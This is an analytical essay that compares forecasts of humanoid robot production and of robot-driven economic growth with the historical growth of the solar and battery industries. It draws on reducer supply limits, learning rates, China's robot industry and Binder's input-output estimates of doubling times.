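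The starting point for a forecast also changes quickly in a young industry. Humanoid output was 50,000 a year in early 2026, which is 4.3 doublings short of a million a year. At the benchmark's pace, output would reach a million a year in early 2037, about three years earlier than if the forecast started from 2025 output. If output doubles every six months, both starting points lead to mid-2028, because the forecast from 2025 output already included the growth that has since happened.

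#### Solar at a similar stage

Solar manufacturing was already a substantial industry when the benchmark period began, so comparing that period with humanoids today puts solar at somewhat of a disadvantage. China's module output grew from 1.34 GW in 2007 to 21 GW in 2011, doubling once a year, more than twice as fast as it did from 2010 to 2025.

China's solar industry was probably already larger in 2007 than the humanoid industry was in 2025. Panels cost about $1 to $4 a watt to make in the 2000s and early 2010s, so China's 1.34 GW in 2007 cost between $1.3 billion and $5.4 billion. Deloitte puts the average price of an industrial humanoid at $14,000–18,000, while UBTECH, a Chinese maker of full-size humanoids, took in roughly $110,000 in revenue, including services, for each one it sold in 2025. At those prices, the 16,000 humanoids of 2025 were worth between $0.2 billion and $1.8 billion.

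Measured against its eventual market, the robot industry today resembles solar at a much earlier stage. Todd thinks demand for capable robots could reach a billion a year. Output in 2025 was 0.0016% of that. The same share of the solar installations forecast for 2030 is about 14 MW, which annual world panel production passed in the 1980s. The world's installed base of panels doubled every 2.3 years on average between 1975 and 2018. Growth may have been faster for short periods, but solar didn't sustain anything close to doubling every six months.

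Humanoids are therefore growing faster than solar did at either stage. Such growth can end abruptly, as it did in China's solar industry, where module output rose by only about 10% in 2012 after European governments cut their subsidies. Humanoid makers could face a similar slowdown if those now buying robots for research and display have enough of them before factories want any.

### What kind of product is a humanoid?

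A solar panel is a set of nearly identical cells behind glass, with no moving parts. A humanoid robot typically has 20 to 40 reducers, and most of its joints also need a motor and sensors. Changing one part often means changing others. For example, a bigger battery makes the robot heavier, so its legs need stronger motors, which drain the battery faster. Under the theories that explain solar's rapid fall in price by the simplicity of panels, a humanoid is more like a car than a panel.

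Needing precise parts is less of a disadvantage for robots than it sounds. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, but they don't need the clean rooms that chip factories do. Battery plants need very dry air, and polysilicon plants need extreme chemical purity, yet both kinds of plant multiplied quickly. The harder problem is getting a humanoid's many precise parts to work together and keep working under load.

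A much more pessimistic reader of Todd's essay compared humanoids with surgical robots and the chambers of chip-making machines, which cost about $3 million each and which workers still largely build by hand. This reader expected that each robot would need its whole body calibrated, and that moving from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Part of that objection is already out of date, because AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). But those robots can't yet do most manual work, and the hands that such work requires may be much harder to mass-produce.

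Hands are also the clearest sign that humanoid design hasn't settled. Some firms use simple grippers, while Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand. Panel makers could copy the same production line many times because buyers mainly wanted cheap watts, but a humanoid maker that builds an automated line today may have to rebuild it when a better hand or leg appears.

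General-purpose robots could be easier to customise, because every customer could buy the same body if new software were enough to change a robot's job. At present, though, Deloitte lists fitting robots into existing workplaces among the main obstacles to adoption, because old equipment and messy data make each site different.

Robots may also wear out sooner. Todd assumes that a humanoid working around the clock lasts three years. If output doubled every two and a half years, about 44% of each year's robots would only replace worn-out ones. At the same growth rate, the share would be 0.1% for panels that last 25 years. A short life gives manufacturers repeat business, but maintaining a given workforce of robots then takes much more factory capacity.

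### The reducer limit

Denain and Rivière estimated which parts might run short by dividing the world's current output of each part by the number in a fairly basic humanoid. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which suit load-bearing joints such as the hips. At six per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. At four per robot, these are also enough for 500,000. The table gives the results for the scarcest parts.

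| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (for tight spaces such as wrists) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

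These ceilings assume that no parts go to robotic arms or other machines, so the real limits are lower. However, the figures for parts other than reducers probably understate production, because public data are scarce. The supply of cameras, bearings and batteries is far from limiting humanoid production. A humanoid that draws 0.3 kilowatts, Todd's figure for Optimus, needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours for an eight-hour shift. Ten million such robots would use about 1% of the world's annual battery production.

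Whether the reducer limit matters depends on how fast humanoid production grows. At the benchmark's pace, output would take eight years to grow from 50,000 a year to 500,000, which would give reducer makers plenty of time to expand. At the current pace, it would take about 20 months, leaving them very little time. Solar module makers ran into the same problem in 2021, when they could build new plants much faster than polysilicon producers could.

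Denain and Rivière think reducer output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, based on firms' current plans. Quadrupling in five years means doubling every two and a half years, the midpoint of the solar and battery benchmark. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase by 2030 plausible if demand for robots jumps. Output would then double every 12 to 18 months, slightly faster than Chinese solar capacity grew in the 2020–2023 boom but slower than it grew from 2006 to 2010, when the industry was much smaller.

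More dexterous robots would reach the limit sooner. Denain and Rivière warn that complex hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, or more than triple it. Finger reducers are much smaller than other reducers, so existing factories might not be able to supply them. But work in warehouses and light manufacturing doesn't require full dexterity, and better software has already let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

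### How many humanoids by 2030?

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027, when firms are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. In their scenario, demand and funding are then practically unlimited, but ordinary engineers and workers still run the factories. The table shows how fast output would have to grow to reach various rates by the end of 2030.

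| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Basis | Doubling time from the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 460,000 | Solar and battery benchmark | 30 months |
| 1.5–3 million | "Clearly achievable" | 9–12 months |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively | 6–8 months |
| 10–30 million | Growth rates after past demand shocks | 5–6 months |

Above 15 million, they think things would have to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need simple hands.

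Their middle range looks optimistic. They expect firms to spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of full-speed production. If output barely grew in 2028, it would have to grow five- to sevenfold a year in 2029 and 2030 to reach 5–10 million. The fastest growth in the demand shocks they studied was 4.65-fold, for American synthetic rubber in the Second World War. Even reaching 1.5–3 million would require roughly three- to fourfold growth a year, similar to that of American aircraft and tanks. Humanoid output is growing about that fast now, but from a much smaller base.

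The assembly space needed is large but not absurd. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 million square metres) of factory, equal to roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière expect that building the plants would take 40,000 people and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

The floor space estimate is based on RoboFab, a factory the American company Agility Robotics designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year, and assumes it will make 60% of that. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 a year, so the assumed output per square foot is at least 12 times today's. Agility plans to employ 500 people there, and the same staffing across 110 million square feet would mean nearly 800,000 workers. Larger plants should need fewer workers per robot, but the lower estimates depend on robot factories becoming as efficient as car plants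 within a few years.

### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

Todd gets a far higher number by assuming that carmakers convert their plants. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so the same mass would make 1.7 billion robots a year. Todd assumes that converted plants would be half as productive per kilogram, which leaves 840 million, or about a billion. He thinks carmakers might reach that output in under five years, since they switched to making tanks and aircraft within a few years in the Second World War.

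The weakest step in Todd's estimate is measuring a factory's capacity in kilograms. A car contains heavy steel panels that a press can stamp out in seconds, while much of a robot's weight is in motors and gears that take many operations to make. Measured by floor space instead, car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot a year, and Denain and Rivière expect humanoid plants to make about 0.09 robots. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's estimate. Robots are smaller than cars, so a mature factory might make more of them per square foot, but a tenfold improvement would be remarkable.

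Parts are an even bigger obstacle. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now. Reaching that would take 11 doublings, or more than two years even if output doubled every ten weeks. Batteries are less of an obstacle. Powering the robots for one eight-hour shift would take 2.4 TWh of batteries, which is more than the world's factories now make in a year but less than their nameplate capacity.

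Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied to Todd with a different calculation that reached the same total. He recalled that output of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in one or two years early in the war, then roughly doubled each year. From this he guessed that humanoid production could grow tenfold a year in an equally urgent effort, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. Todd answered that wartime manufacturers hadn't sustained tenfold annual growth for that long.

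Todd's reply is right. If the number of robots grew tenfold each year for two years and then doubled each year for three, 10,000 robots would become 8 million, less than 1% of a billion. Kokotajlo called his figures wild guesses, and he expected much faster growth if superintelligent AI directed the work.

In Todd's slower scenario, carmakers can't convert their plants and output only doubles every year, so growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 years. At 30% annual growth, which he treats as a lower bound because many large companies have sustained it, it would take 44 years. Conversion is probably most useful for starting production quickly in Western countries, where new factories are slow to build. In China, firms can build a new factory about as quickly as they can convert an old one.

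#### Does solar's learning rate apply?

Todd expects the cost of a humanoid robot to fall from $100,000 to $10,000 as production rises a thousandfold, based on solar's 20% fall in cost per doubling of production. A thousandfold rise is ten doublings, which would cut costs about tenfold at that rate. But Todd applies the rate to doublings of yearly output, when it was measured for doublings of cumulative output.

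The mistake matters only if the growth rate changes, because at a constant rate the cumulative total is a fixed multiple of yearly output. Suppose humanoid output has quadrupled every year so far and now slows to one doubling every two and a half years. By the time yearly output has risen a thousandfold, 25 years later, the cumulative total will have risen about 3,200-fold, or 11.6 doublings, and the cost would be about $7,500. If output instead grew tenfold a year to the same level, the cumulative total would rise only about 830-fold, and the cost would be about $11,500.

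The assumed learning rate matters far more. Todd cites a range of 5–40% across industries, and ten doublings at those rates would leave the cost between $60,000 and $600. At 11%, the rough causal rate that wartime production data suggest for solar, it would be $31,000. A learning rate near 5% would leave robots too expensive for many jobs in poorer countries, so forecasts of near-universal demand depend heavily on a rate that nobody has yet measured for humanoids.

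### China's humanoid industry

China has many of the same advantages in humanoids that it had in solar panels and batteries. Electric cars and humanoids both need battery cells, motors, power electronics, cameras and chips, so robot makers can often buy from firms that already supply carmakers. Many of these suppliers are close to the robot assemblers and their customers. Denain and Rivière think this lets the suppliers improve parts much faster than the Japanese firms that have long made precision reducers. According to the committee report that Tao and Zhang describe, China can now make everything from key chips and components to the finished robot.

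The government is also backing the industry. In 2023 the industry ministry called for mass production of humanoids by 2025. The national plan for 2026–2030 makes robotics central to the industrial system and directs AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) lists robotics, AI and innovative medicine as the country's "new new three" strategic sectors. The original "new three" were solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and electric cars.

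Chinese officials already worry about a repeat of the solar glut. In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the state planning agency, said that China had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or firms from other industries. Li warned against letting very similar products flood the market and crowd out research. According to Counterpoint, two firms, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three-quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. Even if Chinese firms made all the rest, the other 150 or so would have sold fewer than 40 each on average.

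That is too many firms for the current market, but the industry doesn't yet have overcapacity on the scale of solar, because it has built few large factories. One exception is UBTECH, which sold only 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 but ended the year able to make over 6,000 humanoids a year. Competition has begun to affect profits. *宇树上市首份季报* (Z Finance, 2026) reports that Unitree's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, fell from 58.4% in the first quarter of 2026 to 50.6% in the third. Third-quarter revenue was 70% higher than a year earlier, but net profit was 17% lower.

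Unitree's margin is still higher than panel makers' margins, but much of the money goes toward making its robots more capable. The company spent 19% of its third-quarter revenue on research, mainly on AI models, computing power, staff and new products. Solar manufacturers in 2010 already had a working product and could put most of their spare money into factories.

Solar manufacturers also had more certain demand. Feed-in tariffs made panels a fairly safe purchase, and buyers knew the panels would be useful. *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (杜, 2026) reports that Unitree's robots still mostly go to shows and research laboratories, and that firms do not yet use them in production on a large scale. Deloitte expects sales of only 15,000 humanoids for industrial use in 2026, fewer than the whole industry shipped in the first six months.

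If robots became good enough to replace manual workers, they could be cheap enough for employers in rich countries to buy without a subsidy. Todd calculates that a $10,000 robot working around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour in hardware, and under $1 in total, including maintenance, electricity and eventually computing. Solar power needed decades of public support to become competitive, whereas a capable humanoid might pay for itself from the start. However, no government programme can guarantee when engineers will build one.

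## Could robots that build robots grow faster than solar and batteries did?

Robots that build robots could probably grow faster than solar and batteries did, though not by as much as the boldest estimates suggest. People designed, built and staffed every solar and battery factory. If robots could do all of that work, an economy could manufacture its own workforce, and its growth would no longer depend on how many people it could hire. Estimates of the time such an economy would need to double its output are mostly around one year. The figure is closer to two years if the economy runs on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power, and longer if people consume a large share of what it makes.

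### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast robots could double in number using today's physical technology and plentiful AI to direct them. Their first method compares the value of factories with what the factories add in a year. US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so they would need about 2.1 years to produce as much capital as they used. (The original note prints billions, which must be a slip. US manufacturing employs about 13 million people, and $2.6 billion would be $200 of value per worker per year. The ratio is the same either way.)

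Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the doubling time from two years to about one. Two years could be too optimistic, because labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital and complex factories often take more than a year to build. But robots should cost less than workers and could run a factory day and night, and AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

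The simple division ignores two things whose effects nearly cancel. The first is the output of factories that open along the way. With continuous reinvestment, capital would grow at 2.6/5.4, or 48% a year, and double in 1.4 years. The second is wear. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, doubling would instead take 1.8 years. Two years is therefore a fair starting point, but cutting it to one depends on a guess about AI management.

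The second method is to estimate how soon a robot could earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and matched the most productive people might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it were priced at $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price depends on a manufacturer spreading the cost of its factory over many years of output, perhaps ten. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factory would have to pay for itself in about one year, and the factory cost per robot would rise tenfold. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them at the usual pace. Davidson and Hadshar think these extra costs become small at a doubling time of around two years, so they raise their estimate of the doubling time to one to two years. They then cut it to a year or less, because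 AI could take over human design and management work that might account for half of a robot's cost.

A rough calculation supports the range of one to two years. If factories account for a fifth of the $100,000, a robot can earn its full cost within one doubling time only if doubling takes at least about 13 months. If factories account for half, doubling has to take at least about 19 months.

The wage is the weaker assumption. A robot earns $240,000 only if it has a job to do and the tools and materials to do it, and after enough doublings robots would far outnumber vacant jobs. The payback time is a better guide to how eagerly firms would buy the first few million robots than to how fast an economy full of them could grow. Davidson and Hadshar also put less weight on this method.

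Their conclusion is less firm than the headline figure suggests. The main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years". They also support their estimate with solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which they say doubled about every two years, so it is not fully independent of the solar record.

#### Would growth keep speeding up?

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to double faster as they become cheaper. If robots took half as much effort to make, their number could double twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar think, based on cost records from other industries, that the robot population would have to double between one and five times to halve the effort.

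Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The doubling time would approach zero within six years unless physical limits slowed growth.

Solar costs have halved with about every three doublings of production, but solar growth never accelerated like this. World module capacity doubled every 2.8 years on average between 2010 and 2025, even as panels and factories became much cheaper. The comparison is imperfect because solar firms had to sell their panels and could not turn them directly into more factories. Still, solar's record is evidence against assuming that cheaper robots would automatically multiply faster. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that other equipment might not get cheaper as quickly as robots, which would slow the whole expansion.

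*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites evidence that research productivity is falling sharply. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts in which research keeps speeding up growth, but it matters less for a calculation that assumes no new technology beyond automation.

### One industry or a whole economy

Binder makes such a calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a technical series behind the shorter essay on automated growth. The calculation covers the whole economy, including the mines and power plants that a robot factory depends on. A small invented example shows why this scope matters.

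Suppose that $1 of machines can make $1 of new machines a year, that nothing wears out and that labour is free. If all the new machines go into more factories, the industry grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year and doubles in about eight months. Now suppose that making $1 of machines also takes 10 cents of electricity, and that a power plant costs $5 for every $1 of electricity it generates in a year. As long as the industry can buy power from existing plants, it can still grow almost as fast. If it has to build the plants too, each $1 of yearly machine output requires $1.50 of capital:

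growth rate = 1 / (1 + 0.10 × 5) = 0.67 a year

Doubling now takes 12.5 months, or almost 17 if power plants cost twice as much. Electricity is a small item in the factory's budget, but power plants need so much capital that they slow down everything else.

Binder does the same sum for about 400 industries, using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy ore and electricity, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. Other government data give the buildings and equipment that each industry uses and how fast they wear out. In an economy that reinvests everything, output has only three uses:

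*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *λKx*

Here *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output. *A* gives the materials used up per dollar of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *K* the capital needed per dollar of yearly output. The growth rate *λ* is the same for every industry. Solving the equation gives the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain and the mix of industries needed to reach it. This rate is called the maximum self-reproduction rate or Von Neumann growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / *λ*, because *λ* is a continuous rate.

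That mix is very different from today's economy. Machinery rises from 1.1% of US output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4%, and data centres 0.5%.

Binder starts with free labour, then adds the cost of robots ($30,000 each) and the computers that run them. Later steps double the cost of mining and fossil fuels, add average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, and let people consume part of the output. The table converts the resulting growth rates into doubling times in years.

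| Costs included | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock shifts | Every hour, no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and equipment delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects robots to run factories for hours between those in the last two columns, since machines would still need some repairs and time to cool. The doubling time would then be 9 to 14 months if none of the output were consumed. With today's operating hours and consumption included, it is three years, at the slow end of the solar and battery benchmark. An economy that doubles every year would therefore need to run its factories almost continuously and reinvest most of their output.

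The method has worked well on a smaller task. Binder notes that in 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed it, projected America's steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting an economy much like the one in the tables, and projecting one with 16 times the share of machinery is a much bigger extrapolation.

The results are upper limits for an economy that keeps using 2017 American methods. Binder considers them conservative because those methods were designed around expensive human workers. In a later part of the series, Binder removes the capital that exists only to serve workers, and the doubling time with round-the-clock shifts falls to about seven months, before accounting for delays and consumption.

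### Running on solar, batteries and nuclear power

The fastest results assume that the economy can keep burning fossil fuels. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of capital would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, out of about 1,500 billion that remain recoverable. A fivefold increase would need more oil than exists, at least with current technology. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning that much of them would do enormous damage to the climate.

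The next table gives doubling times, in years, for economies powered entirely by one source of electricity. The figures include the cost of robots and computers and assume round-the-clock shifts, but leave out delays and consumption. The comparable figure for fossil fuels is 0.9 years.

| Power source | At 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Wind | 1.2 | 1.1 |
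| Nuclear | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Solar with batteries is the most relevant row for factories that run at night, though four hours of storage would not last until morning. Binder acknowledges that the model leaves out the backup and power lines that real grids also need. Adding the construction delays from the previous table would lengthen the doubling time from 1.9 years to about 2.1. If people also consumed half of the output, doubling would take about four years, which is slower than the benchmark.

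The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains why solar power slows growth so much. It calculates how long each industry would take to produce the amount of its own product needed, directly or indirectly, to replace its existing capital. Steel mills would take 18 days to make the steel needed to replace themselves, and machine tool factories would take 29 days to make the machine tools. A solar power system would take 1.6 years to generate the electricity needed to replace itself.

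An economy that depends on such a system cannot grow at a continuous rate above 1/1.6, or about 64% a year, so it takes at least 1.1 years to double. With the other industries included, the doubling time is 1.4 years. That is longer than the table's 1.1 years for solar without storage, even though this version also removes the capital that serves workers. The series' solar estimates evidently depend a good deal on how Binder models the power system.

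Panels designed for a shorter life could allow much faster growth. Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive decades outdoors, which is of little use if the economy will be many times larger in a few years. Binder sketches a flimsy system designed to last one year and calculates that it could double every ten days to a month. This would require abundant robot labour and new types of solar cell that no one yet makes at scale. Binder also suspects that robots and computer chips would be harder to multiply that quickly because of their long supply chains. Today's solar costs may therefore not be a permanent limit, but the sketch doesn't show how fast the first few doublings would be.

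### The first doubling would take longer

The growth rates above apply once an economy has enough machinery, metal and construction to expand at full speed. Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, so it would first have to shift production. Binder modelled this shift for the United States, using a simplified 71-industry version of the tables, and found that electricity output would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Electricity output grows slowly because the industry is already large and its plants need a lot of capital.

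Machinery and robots start from a much smaller base, so they can grow faster. Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years. Reaching 10 million humanoids a year from the early 2026 pace of 50,000 would take 7.6 doublings. To do that in four years, output would have to keep doubling about every six months, as it does now, and reducer makers would have to keep up.

Investors would compete with everyone else for machine tools and builders during this period. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first and thinks factories might even employ more people until the boom ends.

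Making enough solar panels to double one country's electricity supply in four years looks feasible. The United States uses about 500 GW of electricity on average. Solar panels produce roughly a fifth of their rated power over a year, so doubling the supply would take about 2,500 GW of them. The world's module factories had about 740 GW a year of idle capacity in 2025, enough to make that many in three and a half years. Doubling the world's electricity supply would take about 17,500 GW of panels, or twelve years of production from every existing module factory at full speed. An early robot boom could use the solar industry's idle capacity, but a worldwide one would need many more factories, as well as batteries and power lines.

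Davidson and Hadshar expect AI that directs human workers to boost output before robots can do most physical work. They think better workers could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and an influx of people from office jobs could double it again, for a total of about tenfold. This seems far too high for factories. If a plant already runs at 60% of capacity, better workers can't increase its output tenfold unless its machines also run much faster.

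### Is the benchmark a floor or a ceiling?

In its early years, robot production seems likely to grow at least as fast as solar and battery production did. At the height of the solar boom, manufacturing capacity doubled every 1.7 years, and firms stopped expanding because they ran out of buyers. An automated economy could avoid that problem, since its factories would buy machines, metal and power from one another. Demand would last as long as the owners wanted more growth.

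The argument that human labour also held solar back is weaker. Binder points out that Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because building more factories is pointless without people to staff them. A shortage of workers limits the growth of a whole economy, but a single industry can hire workers from other industries. The solar expansion of 2023 needed at most about 500,000 new workers, and China's workforce exceeds 700 million. Robot workers might have made solar factories cheaper to run, but they probably wouldn't have made the industry expand much faster.

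The same dependence on other industries suggests that a whole economy might be unable to grow faster than the benchmark. Factories for clean energy technology received only about 0.7% of the world's investment in 2023, so solar firms could buy steel, power and machines from suppliers that hardly had to grow. They could also use outside funding, since their own surplus could have paid for at most about half of the growth in 2023. A whole economy has no outside lender, and it has to build more steel mills if it needs twice as much steel.

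At 2023 prices, a chain of solar factories in China could sell enough panels in about nine months to match its own construction cost. That cost excludes the existing power plants, mines and railways that the factories rely on. Binder's calculation includes much of this supporting capital, so it shows an economy running on solar power and batteries growing much more slowly than the factories' sales might suggest.

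The ceiling argument means that solar's pace doesn't prove an entire economy could grow as fast. An economy might still grow at least that fast, since most of Binder's doubling times before consumption are under two years, and solar grew more slowly than its suppliers could have supported.

Robot production could therefore grow in two phases. While the industry is small, it can draw on steel and electricity from the rest of the economy, and robot output could double faster than the benchmark for several years if demand is strong. Once robots and their factories use a large share of the world's power and metal, they can't grow much faster than the power and metal industries do. That could mean doubling every four years with today's solar technology and half of output going to consumption, or still every year or so with cheaper power and very high investment.

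### What could slow it down?

Construction delays slow growth because a factory that takes two years to build ties up materials that could otherwise have doubled in quantity. In Binder's model, if buildings come into use six months after firms pay for them, the doubling time with round-the-clock shifts rises from 0.9 years to 1.0. A two-year delay raises it to 1.4. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually. Simple factories, such as solar module plants, can open within months, so the shorter delays are plausible for at least part of the economy.

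Batteries are a harder test because many plants take years to reach full output after opening. Binder allows weeks or months for installing and commissioning equipment. The data on how intensively factories run also come from a slow-growing economy, where most plants are old. In an economy that doubles every year, half of the capacity is less than a year old. If each plant's output rose evenly to its full rate over two years, the doubling time would increase from 0.9 years to about 1.4. If it took five years, as it can for battery plants, the doubling time would be 1.9. AI might get new plants running much sooner, but the battery record suggests that a slow rise to full output could matter more than slow construction.

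Robots need computing power from advanced chips, which have a long and specialised supply chain. Binder uses an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that matching a human brain takes about one petaflop per second, or a million billion calculations per second. A server with eight advanced chips provides about 30 times that. Ten million robots working around the clock would therefore need about 330,000 servers with 2.7 million chips. The servers and their data centres would cost about $140 billion, roughly half as much as the robots at $30,000 each.

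Making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5, which is reassuring about cost but less so about supply. Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so the true computing requirement could be much more than ten times the central estimate. Assuming higher prices also doesn't account for chip factories being unable to expand in time. The solar industry's polysilicon shortage, which turned into a glut after about two years, is only a partial precedent, because many firms already knew how to build polysilicon plants and far fewer can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

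People may prefer to consume more now instead of reinvesting. An economy that could double every ten months by reinvesting all its output would take 20 months if it reinvested only half. Binder replies that competition would push investment up. If two equally large countries could each grow at a continuous rate of 80% a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half its output, the other would produce about twice as much after two years.

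China's solar industry shows how strong such pressure can be, since rival firms and local governments kept adding factories long after there were enough to meet demand. But nobody had to give up much consumption to pay for those factories, so the solar record can't show whether a whole country would accept flat living standards to grow faster, especially when its factories could be making houses instead.

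**Tasks that resist automation.** Some tasks may still need people. Binder argues that if humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or about 4.3 doublings, before it needed more workers, because people could move over from all the other tasks. If humans had to do one task in five, production could double only about 2.3 times.

This assumes that a former truck driver can do whatever work is left. Battery makers have found that some skills are much scarcer than labour in general. Even experienced firms rely on workers from their old plants to get new plants running. If only experienced process engineers can do the remaining tasks, growth could slow well before the 20-fold point. AI could also remove that shortage, because a system that had learned to run one battery plant might be able to run a hundred. Denain and Rivière point out that firms can copy software almost instantly.

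**Regulation.** Binder accepts that governments would slow the expansion but doubts that they could stop it, because factories would move to places that allowed them, and those places would soon become much richer and better armed. Forethought, a research organisation, says in its summary of a 2026 interview with Binder that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. The published growth rates include the cost of rules that American firms already followed in 2017, but not the effects of bans or years of waiting for permits.

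A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because a maximum growth rate doesn't show whether governments will permit the growth or investors will pay for it.

Solar offers some support for Binder's view that a willing country can go ahead alone. China built most of the world's solar factories, and even its central government couldn't restrain the industry. But those factories made a harmless product that most countries were happy to import. Governments might cooperate much more closely to restrict robot factories that could also produce weapons, and the solar record can't show whether they would succeed.
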